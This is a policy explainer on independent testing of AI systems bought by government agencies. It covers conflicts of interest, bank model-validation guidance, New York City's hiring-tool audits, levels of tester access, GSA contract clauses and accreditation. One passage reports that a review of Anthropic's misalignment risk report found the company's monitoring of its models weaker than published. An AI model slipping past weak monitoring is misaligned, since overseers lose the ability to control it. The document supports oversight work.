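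These gaps in the written standard don't prove that any evaluator has softened a report, but an agency could easily close them in a testing contract. It could ask everyone on the team to declare any work for AI vendors in the past two years and to report job offers received during the test. It shouldn't automatically exclude everyone who has worked for a vendor, because many people who know how to test AI learned it at AI companies.

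Bak-Coleman also points out that evaluators may go easy on a company so that it will invite them back. Disclosure rules don't solve this problem, because the company can still refuse future access to evaluators who write critical reports. An agency has a better remedy because it is the vendor's customer. It can require the vendor, as a condition of purchase, to give access to any tester the agency names, so the vendor can't shut out testers who criticize it.

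### How banks check their models

The Federal Reserve issued guidance in 2011 on the statistical models banks use for decisions such as whom to lend to. Under that guidance, the staff who validate a model should generally have no responsibility for developing or using it and no stake in whether it passes. M-25-21 is less strict about the independent reviewer of an impact assessment, excluding only people who were involved in development.

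In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which calls for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review, not to how the bank organises its staff. A good argument for this change is that a separate validation department is useless if it approves everything. But checking whether a review was rigorous is much harder than checking whom the reviewer reports to, so an agency whose staff can't judge the quality of an AI test would be safer with the 2011 conditions.

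Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks by itself), so it would not cover a benefits tool built on a language model, even if a bank owned the tool. The regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

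The idea of "effective challenge" in the regulators' guidance would suit agencies well. It requires reviewers to have expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. M-25-21 doesn't require its independent reviewer to have that standing.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City already requires independent audits of some of the software that agencies are considering. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring tools need a bias audit from the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

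The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get an impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the impact ratio for women is

24% / 30% = 0.8

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

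The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law. It also does not require auditors to look at age or disability, or at whether the tool picks good candidates. A tool that chose applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1, the best possible result.

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

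The city did little to check compliance. New York's state comptroller found in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) that the department in charge relied on complaints, although few applicants would know enough to make one. The department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2026). Weak enforcement and employers' discretion probably also limited its effect.

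Federal agencies have similar discretion in deciding which of their AI uses are high-impact. An agency could also copy the narrow scope by accident. If its contract for testing the hiring tool required only impact ratios, the tester could fulfill it without noticing that the tool misapplied veterans' preference.

### What each kind of access can show

Even a completely independent tester can draw only the conclusions that its access supports. That access can range from seeing results that the vendor sends back to reading the vendor's own files.

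| What the tester can use | What this can establish | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Results that the vendor returns | What the vendor says the product did on the agency's cases | Whether the product really gave those answers |
| The working product (black-box access) | Error rates, consistency, and any weaknesses the tester finds | Why errors happen, and whether the vendor trained the product on the test cases |
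| The model, its instructions and its training data | The cause of some errors, and any overlap between training and test data | What the vendor already knew, and how officials use the output |
| The vendor's internal records | Failed tests, known faults and unannounced changes | The error rate on the agency's own cases |

Suppose a black-box test finds that the benefits tool makes serious errors on 6% of claims with handwritten payslips, compared with 0.7% of other claims. The agency can then send claims with handwritten payslips straight to officials without knowing the cause.

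The vendor needs to know the cause to fix the problem, and a tester with access to the tool's components could help find it. For example, a claimant who earned $1,200 might appear to have earned $7,200. The tester might find that the scanning software read a handwritten 1 as a 7 before the text reached the language model, so switching to a better model would not fix the error.

The vendor's records could show whether it already knew about a fault, which neither kind of test would show. If another customer reported the same fault in May and the vendor did nothing, the agency has a reason to doubt the vendor's other assurances. But the absence of such a report is only weak evidence that the vendor didn't know.

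With access to the model, the agency may also be able to run it on its own computers. The vendor then never sees the test claims and can't change the model between tests. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the tester doesn't need the developer's permission to run it. The tester would still need the vendor's instructions and settings to reproduce the whole product.

Even a tester with deeper access, such as the model's weights, has to run claims through the tool to learn how often it is wrong. For most decisions about a high-impact use, black-box access to the exact version the agency will use is probably the most valuable kind, and an agency with limited bargaining power should ask for it first.

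Seeing only the results of a test the vendor runs is the weakest kind of access, but M-25-21 allows it when an agency can't access the source code, model or data. An agency that has to rely on such results should withhold the correct answers from the vendor and have someone watch the vendor run the test.

Banks have the same problem with products they buy. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may not share their code, data or methods, but it still expects banks to learn how a vendor's model works and to compare its output with what happens. Banks can make this comparison without the vendor's confidential information if they have good records of outcomes. Benefits agencies often lack such records because they seldom find out when they have wrongly refused a claim.

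### Writing access into the vendor's contract

Most of these kinds of access need the vendor's agreement, which is much easier to get before the purchase. M-25-22 requires contracts to let the agency monitor the product regularly, but that right may not extend to a contractor working for the agency. The vendor's contract should therefore state that a tester chosen by the agency can use the product, and it should list the records the tester can see.

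GSA's October 2026 AI clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model and suspend the model at any time, as Will reported. The June draft allowed suspension until the vendor fixed the performance issues, so the final version makes it easier for an agency to act on a bad result.

According to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), contractors must also supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles". A tester could use these to examine how the vendor tested for bias, but they might not include the vendor's tests of how well the hiring tool reads military job titles. An agency that wants interviews with the vendor's engineers, or error reports from other customers, would be wise to ask for them separately.

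Industry fought the clause throughout its drafting. Palantir, whose platform runs AI models from other companies, asked GSA to withdraw the June draft, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how someone else's AI works (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia objected that some duties would fall on publishers of open models, who may never handle government data. A coalition of contractors said its members could not force AI developers to disclose as many of a model's intermediate steps as the draft required.

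GSA accepted some of this. Under the final clause, contractors must pass requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which is close to what Nvidia wanted. The main contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, told Will that several remaining terms could keep technology companies out of the government market.

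The coalition's objection matters most for testing. A company that resells another firm's model can't give a tester access it doesn't have, whatever its contract requires. If the benefits tool's vendor licenses its language model, the model's developer may also have to agree to deeper access. But the vendor controls the finished product, so it has no similar excuse for refusing a black-box test.

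The government can also assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told Will that people could understand this phrase in very different ways. Testers can't check for such content until someone defines it. Anex-Ries thought the final clause was much better than earlier drafts, but worried that officials could still use its loose wording to put political pressure on a vendor. An agency can reduce that risk by publishing its test criteria before testing starts.

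### When the tester sees more than the public

Vendors have legitimate reasons to keep some material secret, such as details of a security weakness they haven't fixed yet. A tester can agree to keep them confidential, but readers of the final report then have to take part of it on trust.

One recent review shows how much the confidential part can matter. Anthropic had published a report concluding that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by acting on aims their developers did not intend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards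 and training.

Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of the report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the published evidence suggested. An equally careful reviewer who had only the public version would probably have overrated the monitoring.

This is a single case, and the risk is unlike any a benefits tool could cause. But the same thing could easily happen with an ordinary product. A vendor's summary might describe a thorough process for handling faults while its error log shows that most reports wait for months.

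Access to confidential material is of limited use if the vendor can control what the tester writes. CDT's *Assessing AI* (2025) says a credible and reasonably disinterested party can verify a product's characteristics or a company's practices. It distinguishes this from probing a company's claims without limits on what investigators examine or how they describe their findings, which CDT considers necessary for revealing important risks.

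Most testing contracts will be closer to the first, because the agency has to define what it is paying for. It can still leave room for the second by reserving, say, a tenth of the hours for whatever the tester thinks worth investigating. The vendor could review the draft for trade secrets and factual mistakes, but shouldn't be able to delete a finding. If the tester leaves something out of the public version, the tester should state there whether the omitted material made the conclusions better or worse.

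### Who checks the testers

One proposal for helping agencies recognise a good tester is accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that the tester is competent and impartial.

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord in which large AI companies committed to using outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work starts, published methods, and independent checks on the assessors' work.

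Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so it would profit if customers came to expect them. Stricter qualifications could also keep out smaller competitors. The argument about undefined terms is still sound, and it applies equally to agencies, because M-25-21 does not set qualifications for outside testers either.

CDT is more cautious about outside assessment. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. For example, a vendor could use a favourable assessment to deflect complaints. A claimant who lost benefits because of a tool's mistake might be told that an accredited firm had approved the tool, even if the firm had checked only the tool's security.

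Outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring in new expertise, according to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), but it is still notoriously hard to design evaluations that measure what assessors intend. An accreditation body can check that a tester followed its documented method, but if experts disagree about which method works, accreditation means less than it would for a laboratory that measures lead in water.

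The Gujarat trial also gives a reason not to rely on accreditation alone. The regulator certified all the auditors. Their teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. Auditors could lose certification for inaccurate reports, and none could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. They still routinely reported false readings until the researchers changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. The independent quality review Desai calls for would cover the checking, but disclosing a commercial relationship does not remove the incentive it creates.

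Small assessors in particular can easily become financially dependent on the AI companies they evaluate, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned the evaluators and rechecked some of their results, it would have most of the features that worked in Gujarat.

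An agency that needs a tester next month can't wait for such a body, but it can run a small trial. Its officials could first identify 10 serious errors in the tool's answers to 200 old claims, then give each bidder the same claims and answers. A bidder that finds only three of the 10 errors probably isn't ready to test the tool, even if it holds certificates.
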